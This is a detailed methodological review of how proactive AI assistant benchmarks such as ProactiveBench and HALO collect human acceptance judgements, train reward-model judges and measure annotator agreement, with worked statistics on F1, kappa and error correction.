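GPT-4o had a precision of 48.15% and a false alarm rate of 51.85%. About half of its offers failed, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the failures came when the user needed nothing. When Lu and colleagues let the model make up to three offers at a time and counted a success if the reward model accepted any of them, the false alarm rate fell to 36.44%. The users' needs were the same, and they attribute the fall mainly to better proposals, which suggests that many of the original "false alarms" were unsuitable help for a user who did need some.

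### Whose acceptance it was

The annotators were computer science students who received rewards for their work, according to the conference version of the paper; the preprint doesn't identify them. Only the conference version includes the annotation guidelines. Under these, annotators judged which tasks fit "your potential needs" without excessively disrupting their normal workflow. They were therefore meant to put themselves in the user's place rather than work out what this particular user was like.

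The labels therefore record what computer science students thought they would accept. The benchmark's three settings are coding, writing and daily life. For coding, students may be a reasonable stand-in for many users, although an experienced programmer could have no use for an offer that a beginner would welcome. For the other two, there is less reason to expect students' preferences to be typical. Both versions of the paper recommend that future studies evaluate proactive assistants with users.

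### What the five most similar proposals leave out

Cosine distance measures how much two texts differ after a program has turned each into a list of numbers, or vector. For vectors u and v it is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as the directions diverge. Keeping the five proposals with the smallest total distance is an easy way to drop garbled or odd ones, but it also removes good ideas that only one model produced.

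Suppose a user is reading the documentation for a payment service and searches for a tutorial on logging in. Six of the nine models generate offers to summarise tutorials, two generate offers to bookmark the page, and one generates a warning that the documentation is for an outdated version. The annotators will probably see five offers to summarise tutorials. The warning may have been the only help worth an interruption, but nobody will judge it. If the annotators don't want a summary, they will choose "reject all", which records the event as one where the user needed nothing, even though the annotators rejected only one idea.

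Kong and colleagues also favoured popular suggestions when they built ProactiveMobile, but they first grouped similar candidates and kept three different needs. ProactiveBench may instead collect five judgements on one need, which would make the dataset less varied than its size suggests. If all 1,760 entries came in groups of five, they would cover only 352 points in the recorded activity.

Similarity between proposals also measures what language models tend to offer, which may differ from what users want. This step cannot detect such a difference.

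### When three annotators give three answers

With these three options, every annotator can make a different choice. Suppose annotators A, B and C see two offers of help with the call from the school.

| | Put the call through | Remind the user at 15:00 | Sees a need for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accept | reject | yes |
| B | reject | accept | yes |
| C | reject all | reject all | no |
| Majority | reject | reject | yes |

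The first offer received one "accept", one "reject" and one "reject all". Lu and colleagues don't explain how they settled such cases, but the published entry stores each vote as true or false, so both kinds of rejection probably counted as false. If so, the offer and the reminder would each be rejected by two votes to one.

The value of N is less clear. Lu and colleagues set it to 1 if a proposal "is labeled as accepted", which could mean accepted by the majority or by a single annotator. If a majority is required, N is 0 here and silence counts as correct, even though two of the three annotators wanted the assistant to help. If one annotator is enough, N is 1 and silence counts as a mistake. A separate vote on whether the user needed help would avoid the ambiguity, and the "special events" show that the annotation tool could collect one.

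### How HALO's annotators judged a response

Pei and colleagues had annotators directly judge cases where the assistant took no action. HALO contains 400 scenarios, eight for each of 50 invented people. Each scenario is a sequence of four to six events built around one need, which may be a missing prerequisite for a future activity, a blocked task, a risk or an optional opportunity. The assistant sees the events up to a given point, called a checkpoint. It can search the person's apps, databases and files any number of times before taking one action or none. Pei and colleagues tested ten models and sampled two checkpoints per model in each scenario, for a total of 8,000 responses.

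Twenty annotators judged the responses. They saw the events so far, anything the assistant had looked up, its response and the result of carrying the response out. They began by confirming or correcting an action level that the software had filled in. The school's call could lead to a response at any of the four levels:

| Level | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, observation | Looks up information or does nothing | Leaves the phone silent |
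| L1, attention | Draws the user's attention to something | Shows a banner that the school rang |
| L2, preparation | Prepares something without committing the user | Drafts a text to the school |
| L3, execution | Changes the user's commitments or affects other people | Sends the text |

A higher level isn't inherently better. The annotator then accepts or rejects the response based on whether its help is useful, fits the evidence, and has the right timing and scope. Silence can be acceptable even when there is a need, so annotator B could accept silence at 14:20 and a reminder at 15:00 without claiming that the parent needed nothing.

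Annotators then label the timing and intensity of each intervention they reject, for example as premature or excessive. If they reject a decision to stay silent, they label it only as "inaction". Accepted responses automatically count as appropriate in both timing and intensity, so the timing data don't show when an accepted reminder came slightly too early.

### Too early or too much

Acceptability, the share of responses that annotators accepted, ranged from 30.38% to 72.88%. The table shows five of the ten models, and each figure is a percentage of that model's 800 responses.

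| | Accepted | Silent (L0) | Wrongly silent | Premature | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.88 | 30.13 | 7.38 | 10.50 | 7.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.75 | 31.75 | 6.75 | 10.88 | 8.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.75 | 3.88 | 0.13 | 27.63 | 19.25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.13 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 25.38 | 19.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.38 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 27.75 | 17.25 |

The annotators rejected 3,575 responses. They judged 2,188 of these (61.20%) premature, excessive or both, and flagged 291 as irrelevant to the user's need. About 220 were cases of inaction. The rejected responses were therefore usually relevant, but came too soon or went too far.

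The 61.20% depends partly on how Pei and colleagues built the scenarios. They told the language model that wrote the scenarios to include at least one point where help would come too early and one where it would come too late. An assistant that acts at every opportunity will therefore fail at least once in each scenario. Premature responses were almost three times as common as belated ones, which could mean that models tend to act early, or that the scenarios contain more early moments than late ones. Pei and colleagues caution that the results do not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

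Comparing two models at the same checkpoints avoids some of this difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash at the 623 checkpoints they shared, by 28.89 percentage points. Its additional accepted interventions raised its acceptability by 5.94 points, but it lost 20.71 points by intervening where annotators would have accepted silence, a net loss of 14.77. Intervening more doesn't always lower acceptability. Qwen3.8-27B also intervened far more often than the older and smaller Qwen3.5-9B at shared checkpoints, and its acceptability was 14.43 points higher.

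The diagnoses also show that a rejection alone reveals little about whether the user needed help. Annotators rejected 238 well-timed L3 actions that went too far, but in 178 of those cases they accepted another model's reminder or preparation at the same checkpoint. They also rejected 329 well-timed reminders that offered too little help, and in 229 of those cases another model's reminder at the same checkpoint was acceptable. In most of these cases, the user needed help but the assistant offered the wrong amount.

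Better reminders often contained facts that the assistant had looked up. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders from assistants that had read a database record or file, and 40.8% of the rest. The two groups came from different mixtures of models and checkpoints, but Pei and colleagues still found a difference of 9.25 points after adjusting for both.

### The "kitchen sneakers" message

In one family scenario, a stored authorisation allows the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly those words, and the annotator accepted the response. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the response as excessive. Both models had found the restriction and took an L3 action at the same moment for the same need, so their actions differed only in scope.

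The verdict follows from what the user had authorised, so another annotator who read the authorisation would probably reach the same one. An annotator who considered only usefulness might have preferred the longer message, which could well have been more useful to the recipient because two words explain very little.

Other verdicts don't rest on such a rule. If the authorisation had simply allowed "a short message about the sneakers", annotators could have disagreed about whether the extra details were helpful or intrusive. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that borderline responses can be useful to some users and intrusive to others.

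### One verdict per response

In HALO, a single annotator judged all ten models' responses to a given scenario, so each response has one verdict. This allows a larger dataset, since with three verdicts per response the same amount of work would have covered about 2,667 responses, or 133 scenarios instead of 400.

Keeping the annotator fixed also makes comparisons between models fairer. If different people judged Gemini and Claude on the same scenario, a difference in scores could reflect a stricter annotator rather than a worse assistant. In HALO, the same person judges both, so a strict annotator is strict with both models. Personal taste still affects the results, however, because an annotator who dislikes interruptions will be hardest on the models that interrupt most.

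Because only one annotator judged each response, nobody can tell a clear verdict from a contested one. A reminder marked "premature" may have been obviously too early, nine other annotators might have accepted it, or the label could be a slip. Two reviewers audited each scenario before the annotation began, but their audit can't show whether a second annotator would have accepted the same responses. A second opinion would have been especially useful for optional opportunities, where doing nothing causes no loss and tastes may differ most. Annotators accepted 55.85% of responses there, about the same as for the other kinds of need, but acceptance rates don't measure how much people would disagree.

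Judging a whole scenario may also influence an annotator's later verdicts, because someone who has already seen the fifth event may find it hard to judge a response to the second event only on what was known then.

Small differences between models deserve little weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3 Flash all scored between 54.13% and 56.63%. When Pei and colleagues adjusted for which checkpoints each model had received, gaps between models changed by up to 3.27 points, although the ranking stayed the same. The 17-point gap between the two Gemini models is much harder to attribute to chance.

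The twenty annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, and Pei and colleagues warn against treating the scores as universal user preferences. A shared briefing and a practice run helped the annotators apply the criteria in the same way, but the scores still couldn't reflect preferences that nobody in the group held.

The verdicts also don't cover what it is like to use an assistant over time, because the software resets the scenario before each checkpoint and the annotator judges each reminder as if the assistant had never sent one before. An assistant could remind the parent about the school at three successive checkpoints and have all three reminders accepted, even though a parent who received all three might turn the assistant off.

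## Reward models trained on acceptance judgements

An acceptance judgement applies only to the offer the annotator saw, and each new assistant makes different offers. Testing one assistant on 233 events could require 699 new judgements in total from three annotators, and testing ten could require 6,990. Lu and colleagues instead used their labels to train a reward model, which takes the events and an offer as input and predicts whether most annotators would have accepted the offer.

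### From three votes to an automatic judge

Lu and colleagues turned the votes into a judge in four steps:

1. They wrote a prompt that tells the model to evaluate the assistant's proposal as the user. The events and the proposal follow. If the assistant stayed silent, the proposal is empty.
2. They set the majority label, "accepted" or "rejected", as the correct answer. The model has to write a short first-person explanation before it.
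3. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, on 1,640 of the 1,760 entries. This took about an hour and a half on eight graphics processors.
4. They compared the model's verdicts with the majority label on the other 120 entries, and then used the model to score assistants.

The annotators only ticked boxes, so Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write explanations for the judgements, and the reward model presumably learned from those explanations. In one published verdict, a user spends almost three minutes on search results for "remote working software" and the assistant stays silent. The judge accepts the silence, partly because the user has not "indicated a need for assistance". But a proactive assistant is supposed to find needs that the user has not indicated. The silence may still have been right, but the lack of an indicated need is a poor reason to think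 so.

### What the 120 test entries show

Lu and colleagues report percentages for four cases, and the percentages imply 30 entries per case. The table converts them to counts of correct verdicts. The last row is calculated for a judge that accepts everything.

| | Missed needs (should reject) | Correct silences (should accept) | Wanted offers (should accept) | Unneeded offers (should reject) | Total of 120 | F1 |
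|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 24 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 110 | 91.80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 17 | 26 | 10 | 70 | 63.24% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 10 | 25 | 30 | 2 | 67 | 67.48% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, untuned | 24 | 9 | 29 | 4 | 66 | 58.46% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 61 | 67.04% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 66.67% |

The majority accepted 60 entries. The reward model accepted 62, including 56 of those 60, so its F1 is 2 × 56 / (60 + 62) = 91.80%. This is less impressive given that a judge that accepts everything would score 66.67%. Kappa is a fairer summary here, at 0.83 for the reward model and 0.02 for GPT-4o.

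The reward model judged all 60 offers correctly but only 50 of the 60 silences. These results are imprecise because each case has only 30 entries. The 95% interval for 24 out of 30 runs from about 61% to 92%, and a score of 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 88%.

The test may also have been too easy. Lu and colleagues describe the split between training and test entries as random, although a purely random draw would be very unlikely to produce exactly 30 of each case. If they drew entries individually, two similar offers about the same event could have been split between the training and test sets, so the model would have been tested on a situation already in its training data.

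### The wrong offer to a user who needs help

By the paper's definitions, the four cases leave out a common situation:

| | User needs help | User needs no help |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant silent | missed need | correct silence |
| Offer accepted | wanted offer | |
| Offer rejected | not in the test | unneeded offer |

Annotator B saw a need but rejected the offer to put the school's call through, so this judgement belongs in the cell marked "not in the test". Lu and colleagues define the cases the same way in the notes to their public code. The one annotated entry printed in the paper records separately whether the user needed help and whether the proposal was valid, so the data format could represent a rejected offer where help was needed. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they dropped such entries or counted them as unneeded offers.

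Rejecting a wrong offer to a user who does need help is probably harder than rejecting an unneeded offer. A judge can reject an unneeded offer on the evidence that the user has only switched between two programs, but to reject a wrong one it has to identify which help the user wanted. Wrong offers to users who need help also seem to be common, judging by how far GPT-4o's false alarm rate fell when it could make three offers. The judge's score of 30 out of 30 on unneeded offers doesn't measure how well it rejects these wrong offers.

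### Why untuned models made poor judges

GPT-4o accepted 119 of the 120 entries, including all 30 unneeded offers, although its instructions were to accept only valuable tasks. Lu and colleagues conclude that existing models can't infer what the user might need and tend to accept arbitrary help. This explains why GPT-4o accepted the offers, but not why it also accepted 59 of the 60 entries where the assistant stayed silent.

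The untuned LLaMA-3.1-8B fits their explanation better. It accepted 55 of 60 offers and rejected 45 of 60 silences, so it usually favoured offering help. Fine-tuning most improved its judgements of unneeded offers, from 4 correct out of 30 to all 30. Its score on missed needs stayed at 24 correct.

These failures come from 2024 models tested with one prompt, so they don't show that today's language models need fine-tuning to judge offers of help.

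### The scores that the judge produced

Lu and colleagues used the reward model to score eight assistants on events recorded on real computers. The best, a version of Qwen2-7B they had trained on their own synthetic data, reached an F1 of 66.47%. The paper gives only percentages, but the counts below reproduce them to within 0.01 percentage points. "Proactive" marks the two assistants that Lu and colleagues trained.

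| | Offers made | Offers accepted | Silences accepted | Silences rejected | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive | 223 | 111 | 4 | 0 | 50.66% | 66.47% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Proactive | 211 | 105 | 15 | 1 | 52.86% | 66.25% |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 104 | 9 | 2 | 49.78% | 64.60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 205 | 93 | 20 | 2 | 49.78% | 62.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 224 | 79 | 3 | 0 | 36.12% | 52.15% |
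| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67 | 25 | 94 | 66 | 52.42% | 31.65% |

The assistant with the highest F1 offered help at all but four events. F1 does little to penalize this, because it gives no credit for correct silence and an assistant that always offers help can't miss a need. Claude 3 Sonnet stayed silent at 160 events and has by far the lowest F1 but the second-highest accuracy of the eight, so anyone who cares about interruptions would rank these assistants differently.

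After training, the reward model accepted 49.76% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's offers, up from 38.16%. Some of that gain may reflect learning what the reward model accepts rather than better offers. Lu and colleagues describe the reward model as a stand-in for the user when the training data was generated. If it filled that role throughout, the assistants were trained on offers it had accepted and then scored by the same model.

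The judge's verdicts are also slightly inconsistent. It accepted Claude 3 Sonnet's silence at 94 of the 233 events, so at most 139 can have involved a need. But when GPT-4o-mini made up to three offers at a time, the judge accepted one at 145 events, so it must have accepted both silence and an offer at six events or more. A person could reasonably accept both, but the benchmark's definition rules that out.

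### Where the text and the tables disagree

Several statements in the paper don't match its tables. For most of the assistants, including the best one, the percentages fit a total of 227 events, but the text gives 233. The main text counts correct silences towards recall, while the formula in the appendix leaves them out, and the table follows the appendix. Under the main text's definition, Claude 3 Sonnet's recall would be about 64% instead of 27.47%.

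The preprint by Lu and colleagues has larger discrepancies. In its text, LLaMA-3.1-8B improves from 44.78% to 61.74% and the best F1 is 66.07%, but its table gives 55.06% to 66.25% and 66.47%. The conference version corrects the text to match the table. One version also says the reward model trained for three passes through the data and the other says five, yet every test result is identical. At least one description of the training is probably wrong, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce the reward model.

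### Feedback from the judge to the assistant

Lu and colleagues also had the assistant draft a proposal and then revise it after receiving feedback from the judge. The figures are in percent.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.11 | 48.15 | 64.60 |
| GPT-4o with feedback | 56.76 | 55.26 | 56.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.00 | 35.28 | 52.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini with feedback | 55.45 | 63.54 | 59.22 |
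| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98.86 | 38.16 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B with feedback | 77.08 | 42.52 | 54.81 |

Precision rose for all three models, but recall fell sharply because the models tended to stay silent after receiving feedback. An accept-or-reject label encourages this because it gives no reason for a rejection, and silence is often the safe response. The paper's text reports a marked improvement in F1 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but its table shows a slight fall.

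Feedback worked better when the assistant could make three offers. In that setting, LLaMA-3.1-8B improved from 69.10% to 74.76%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed, at 77.53% and 79.05%.

The same model gave the advice and marked the result, so higher precision shows that an assistant can learn to satisfy that model, but not that users would be more satisfied. The problem would be worse if the reward model filtered an assistant's messages before the user saw them, as Lu and colleagues suggest in their notes to the code. If the same model also scored that assistant, precision would be 100% by construction, because every remaining offer would be one the model had already accepted.

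### Correcting a score for known errors

A judge with known error rates distorts scores in a predictable way. The correction needs two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable responses that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable responses that it rejects. The observed acceptance rate is then

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

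true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

On the 120 test entries, the reward model's sensitivity is 56/60, or 0.933, and its specificity is 54/60, or 0.90. Correcting an observed rate of 50% for these errors gives (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.833 = 48%. The model overstates true rates below 60% and understates those above it. A true 20% would appear as 27%, and a true 90% as 85%.

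The uncertainty is larger than the correction. Lee and colleagues' formula for a confidence interval accounts for chance in both the assistant's test and the judge's. With 227 events, an observed 50% and 120 test entries for the judge, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 58%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set by hand, then adding more of whichever kind of response, acceptable or unacceptable, contributes more to the uncertainty.

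### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in use as in its test, which is doubtful for ProactiveBench. The judge made all its test errors on silences, which were half of the test entries, but the best assistant stayed silent at fewer than 2% of events. If we use only the test results for offers, sensitivity and specificity are both 1, so the correction leaves the observed 50% unchanged.

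The wrong offers missing from the test could matter much more. Suppose an assistant makes 100 offers:

| | Offers | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants the offer | 40 | 40 |
| The user needs nothing | 30 | 0 |
| The user needs different help | 30 | 10 |

The judge accepts 50 offers, but users want only 40. Its specificity on these offers is 50/60. The formula correctly returns 40% with that value, but returns 48% or 50% with the values from the published test. The only remedy is to have people label some of the assistant's actual offers.

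Lee and colleagues state that their estimate stays unbiased when the test data and the labelled data have different distributions. This is true if only the proportion of acceptable responses changes, because sensitivity and specificity are each measured within one group, either the acceptable or the unacceptable responses. It is not true if the unacceptable responses become harder to recognise.

The formula also becomes unreliable when a judge can barely distinguish the two classes. In the test, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1/60, so the denominator is 1/60 and a one-point change in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by 60 points.

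Finally, Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure, and they treat the result as the truth. For ProactiveBench, even a perfect correction would therefore recover what at least two of three computer science students would have accepted, rather than what the user wanted.

### Comparing assistants, and the judges that came later

A judge can be more accurate for one assistant than for another, for example if it learned to recognise one assistant's style of offer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore treats comparing models as a different task from scoring one. Researchers following its checklist report whether they corrected their scores, how they collected the human labels, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. For comparisons, they should also check whether the judge's quality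 differs between the models, since a large difference makes a shared correction hard to defend. Even a modest remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied models, such as the top two assistants on ProactiveBench, which were 0.22 points of F1 apart.

A later result on the same benchmark shows how easy it is to miss a change of judge when comparing scores. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained an assistant based on Qwen3-8B and tested it on ProactiveBench. They replaced the reward model with a panel of three prompted models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which voted on whether the user needed help and would accept it. The panel's votes matched the consensus of seven volunteers on 89.1% of 229 events, with a kappa of 0.71. A panel of prompted models can therefore judge offers reasonably well, even with GPT-4o as a member.

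Fu and colleagues report an F1 of 86.61% for their new assistant, about 20 points above the 66.47% they give for Qwen2-7B-Proactive. But all 25 of their figures for the five assistants from 2024 are identical to those that Lu and colleagues obtained from the reward model. They were almost certainly copied, in which case the 20-point gap compares a score from the panel with one from the reward model. When the panel scored both models, the new assistant got 86.61% and DeepSeek-R1, its teacher model, got 83.28%. Human experts put the two at 84.85% and 82.05%. These scores are good evidence that the new assistant improves on DeepSeek-R1 by about three points, but it is unclear how much of the other 17 points is real.

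The weights of the reward model have been public since March 2025, but other recent benchmarks also use different judges:

- *π-Bench* checks whether a task is complete with programs or with a model that follows a written list of criteria.
- *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations, uses GPT-5.4. Its agreement with human raters was 0.59 on a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The ranking of assistants stayed the same with judges from other model families, but agreement on individual items was only moderate.
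- *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) combines fixed rules with the average verdict of two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A prompted judge is easier to replace than a trained one, and it doesn't reproduce the preferences of one group of annotators. But it has its own biases, which only a comparison with human labels can reveal.

### What a majority label discards

Suppose annotators A and B would accept a reminder at 15:00 to ring the school, and C would not. The majority label is "accept", the same as if all three had agreed. A reward model trained on majority labels learns to predict acceptance with certainty in both cases.

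The loss function shows why. If p is the model's predicted probability of acceptance and s is the target, the usual training loss is

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p = s, so training pushes p towards s, which is 1 when the target is the majority label and 2/3 when it is the share of votes.

Over many similar entries, majority labels also exaggerate the more common judgement. If 70% of people would accept a certain kind of offer, the majority of three random annotators will accept it 78% of the time. A model trained on those labels will predict an acceptance rate near 78%, while one trained on vote shares will predict a rate near 70%. If the models have to output yes or no, both will always output yes, even though 30% of people would decline. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented sociodemographic groups and carried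 that bias into the trained models.

An assistant could make use of the lost information. Fu and colleagues let theirs offer help only if

p(accept) ≥ C₁ / (C₁ + p(need) × C₂)

where C₁ is the cost of a false alarm and C₂ the cost of a missed need. If the need is certain and a false alarm costs three times as much, the threshold is 3/4. The assistant would make an offer that everyone accepts and withhold one that only two thirds accept. A model trained on majority labels would give both a probability near 1, and the user would get both offers. The rule does need reliable probabilities. When Fu and colleagues tested it without the rest of their system, it reached an F1 of 70.29%, compared with 80.74% for a fixed threshold of 0.5, and they blame poor estimates of need.

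A reward model's predicted probability of acceptance does not measure how much people disagree. A value of 2/3 may be a prediction that two of three people would accept, or that everyone would give the same answer, with a 2/3 chance that they would all accept.

### Predicting the spread of answers

Several kinds of model represent disagreement among annotators, mostly for judging chatbot answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares a reward model trained on majority labels with one trained on vote shares, and with others that predict an average score and a standard deviation. The experiments use Llama models of three sizes and four public datasets of about 8,000 to 40,000 examples.

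A standard deviation still can't distinguish a divided group from one with a wide range of mild opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that predicts the whole distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. In the two datasets the paper analyses, annotators often fell into clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering slightly around an average. The model predicted multiple peaks more often where annotators disagreed more.

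Distinguishing divided users from uniformly lukewarm ones would be useful for device snapshots. If half of users want the school's call immediately and half want no interruption, the assistant should find out which its user prefers. If everyone is lukewarm, asking would waste their attention. Accept-or-reject votes can't separate the two situations, because both can produce a 50–50 split. Graded scores like the five-point scale in ContextAgentBench could separate them, but only if several people scored each snapshot.

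### Predicting each annotator's answer

Other models predict how a particular person would label an item. Xu and Jurgens describe a family of these models that turns the item and the annotator into vectors and predicts the label from both. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model also uses demographic information. A developer chooses the make-up of a jury, and the model predicts each member's vote. The developer could compare how a jury of parents and a jury of people without children would vote on interrupting an appointment for the school. The predictions for parents would be unreliable unless enough parents had labelled the training data.

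These methods need several labels per item, or at least a record of who gave each label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that many datasets have neither, and examines whether language models can predict disagreement without them. Earlier work it cites found the models' performance limited on a standard task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

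None of these experiments used device snapshots, although some of the necessary data exists. ProactiveBench stores three votes for each entry, so anyone could retrain its reward model on vote shares without collecting new labels. But the published entries don't identify who cast each vote, so researchers could not model individual annotators unless the annotators' votes appear in the same order in every entry. For HALO, Pei and colleagues recruited twenty annotators who gave an average of 400 verdicts each, which is enough to start learning a person's taste. However, no two of them judged the same response, so a model could not distinguish a strict annotator from one who happened to get worse responses.

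## How far annotators agree, and why they differ

Few benchmark builders report how often their annotators agreed about what a device's user needed. The table shows the main figures for phones and computers. Two of them come from a related task in *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (Kahlon, Galgani and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant carrying out a request on a phone has to decide when to stop and ask the user something.

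| | Question | Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Would the user accept this offer, or this silence? | 3 annotators, 120 entries | 91.67%, calculation not explained |
| Pei and colleagues | Is this scenario sound? | 2 reviewers for each of 400 scenarios | 58.75%, kappa about −0.08 (calculated from their counts) |
| Kahlon and colleagues | Should the assistant contact the user at this step? | 2 annotators, 200 recordings | kappa 0.64 |
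| Kahlon and colleagues | How necessary is the contact, from 1 to 5? | the same 2 annotators | correlation 0.78 |

### What 91.67% could mean

Lu and colleagues write in one place that their annotators reached a consistency rate of "over 91.67%" on the test entries, and in another that they reached "up to 91.67%". Neither the main text nor the appendix explains the calculation. The reward model's accuracy on the same 120 entries is also 91.67% (110 correct verdicts), so the figure for people may be the model's accuracy, repeated by mistake. If it does describe the annotators, it has at least three possible meanings:

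| Possible meaning | Entries on which the annotators split | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agree on 91.67% of entries | 10 | 0.89 |
| Two of the three, picked at random, agree 91.67% of the time | 15 | 0.83 |
| An annotator matches the majority label 91.67% of the time | 30 | 0.67 |

Each meaning gives a whole number of entries, so the arithmetic can't rule any of them out. The kappas are based on the assumption that the majority accepted about half of the split entries. Contested items would make up between 8% and 25% of the test set, depending on the meaning.

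Any of these would be high agreement for such a subjective question, but the choice of test entries may have raised it. The test has no cases where a user needed one kind of help and was offered another, and those are probably harder to judge. Lu and colleagues collected three votes on all 1,760 entries, so they could calculate agreement for the whole dataset without new labels.

### The audit of HALO's scenarios

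Before anyone judged the assistants' responses in HALO, two reviewers audited each of the 400 scenarios. They checked whether the events made sense as causes and effects, whether the timing and evidence were right, and whether the assistant could help within its authority. Each reviewer could approve the scenario, ask for a revision or reject it. Pei and colleagues don't publish a kappa, but it can be calculated from the number of scenarios they report for each pair of votes.

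Of the reviewers' 800 votes, 593 (74.1%) were approvals. The table compares the published counts with the counts expected if every vote had the same chance of being an approval, regardless of the scenario.

| | Scenarios | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers approve | 214 | 220 |
| One approves | 165 | 153 |
| Neither approves | 21 | 27 |

Treating each vote as "approve" or "not approve" gives

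Pₒ = (214 + 21) / 400 = 58.75%

Pₑ = 0.74125² + 0.25875² = 61.64%

κ = (0.5875 − 0.6164) / (1 − 0.6164) ≈ −0.08

Keeping "needs revision" and "reject" separate gives −0.06. With 400 scenarios, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about −0.17 to 0.02, so the true value could well be zero. Knowing that one reviewer objected was almost no help in predicting whether the other would. Of the 207 votes against approval, only 42 (20%) were on scenarios that both reviewers objected to. Of the 32 outright rejections, 27 were on scenarios that the other reviewer had approved.

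Each vote covered a whole scenario of four to six events and several criteria at once, so the disagreement doesn't show that people can't agree on what a user needs. A reviewer who wanted one timestamp corrected would count as disagreeing with a colleague who approved, even if both saw the same need. The votes can also overstate agreement, because two reviewers who objected for unrelated reasons count as agreeing.

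A program and a language model had also removed the most obvious faults by rejecting 168 of 568 candidate scenarios before people saw any. If the remaining faults were hard to spot, two careful reviewers could easily have noticed different ones.

A third reviewer settled the 165 split cases and approved 75 of them (45%). That is well below the general approval rate of 74%, so many of the objections probably had some merit. But the third reviewer saw only cases that someone had objected to, and may have looked harder for faults if they knew this. Pei and colleagues then sent 111 scenarios for revision, so the votes apply to the drafts rather than the finished benchmark.

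The audit is also the only part of HALO for which anyone can calculate agreement, because elsewhere each response has only one verdict. An appendix headed "Annotation Consistency" describes how the organisers recruited and prepared the twenty annotators, but gives no agreement statistic.

### When a phone assistant should ask

Kahlon and colleagues started with recordings of people doing tasks on real phones, such as booking a train from London to Brighton. Two professional annotators reviewed each recording step by step, imagining that they were operating the phone for somebody who couldn't. They marked any step at which they would have to contact the user, wrote the message, and scored how necessary it was. In the train booking, the question at the marked step is which London station the user wants to leave from.

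A score of 5 means the next action is impossible without an answer, such as when an app asks for the current password. Asking whether to add a subject line to an email scored 3. Asking whether to save a file in the default downloads folder scored 1, because the question might annoy some users.

Both annotators labelled 200 of the recordings, and their kappa for whether a step called for contact was 0.64. About 6% of steps in the full dataset did. If p is the share of steps that each annotator marked, and it is the same for both, then the share of one annotator's marks that the other confirmed is

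κ(1 − p) + p = 0.64 × 0.94 + 0.06 = 0.66

Each annotator therefore marked about two thirds of the steps that the other marked. At the dataset's average of 4.7 steps per recording, the 200 recordings would contain about 940 steps. Both annotators would have marked about 37 of these, and only one would have marked about another 38. Percent agreement would be 96%, but the annotators would disagree on about half of the steps that either of them had marked.

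Some of those disagreements may be about timing. One annotator might ask about the departure station on the search page and the other on the results page. Comparing their labels step by step can count this as a disagreement, even though both would ask the same question. Kahlon and colleagues found that whenever both annotators marked the same step, their messages meant the same thing.

This task is narrower than finding an unstated need, because the user has already asked for something. The guidelines also prevent many possible disagreements by specifying that the assistant never suggests a different task, never asks for help with navigation, and asks only about what it needs for its next action. Kahlon and colleagues also tried to remove deliberately vague requests, such as browsing for a product, which would have needed a longer conversation. Annotators working from device snapshots have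 no request to start from, so a kappa of 0.64 is probably near the upper end of what to expect from them.

### Benchmarks with no figure for needs

PIRA-Bench, ContextAgentBench and ProactiveMobile all rely on people to decide or check what the user needed, but none reports an agreement statistic for those decisions. In PIRA-Bench and ProactiveMobile, three people labelled each item separately before a vote, so the data needed to calculate agreement must have existed. PARE-Bench sets the goals itself, so it has no independent labels to compare.

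### Raters with a rubric in front of them

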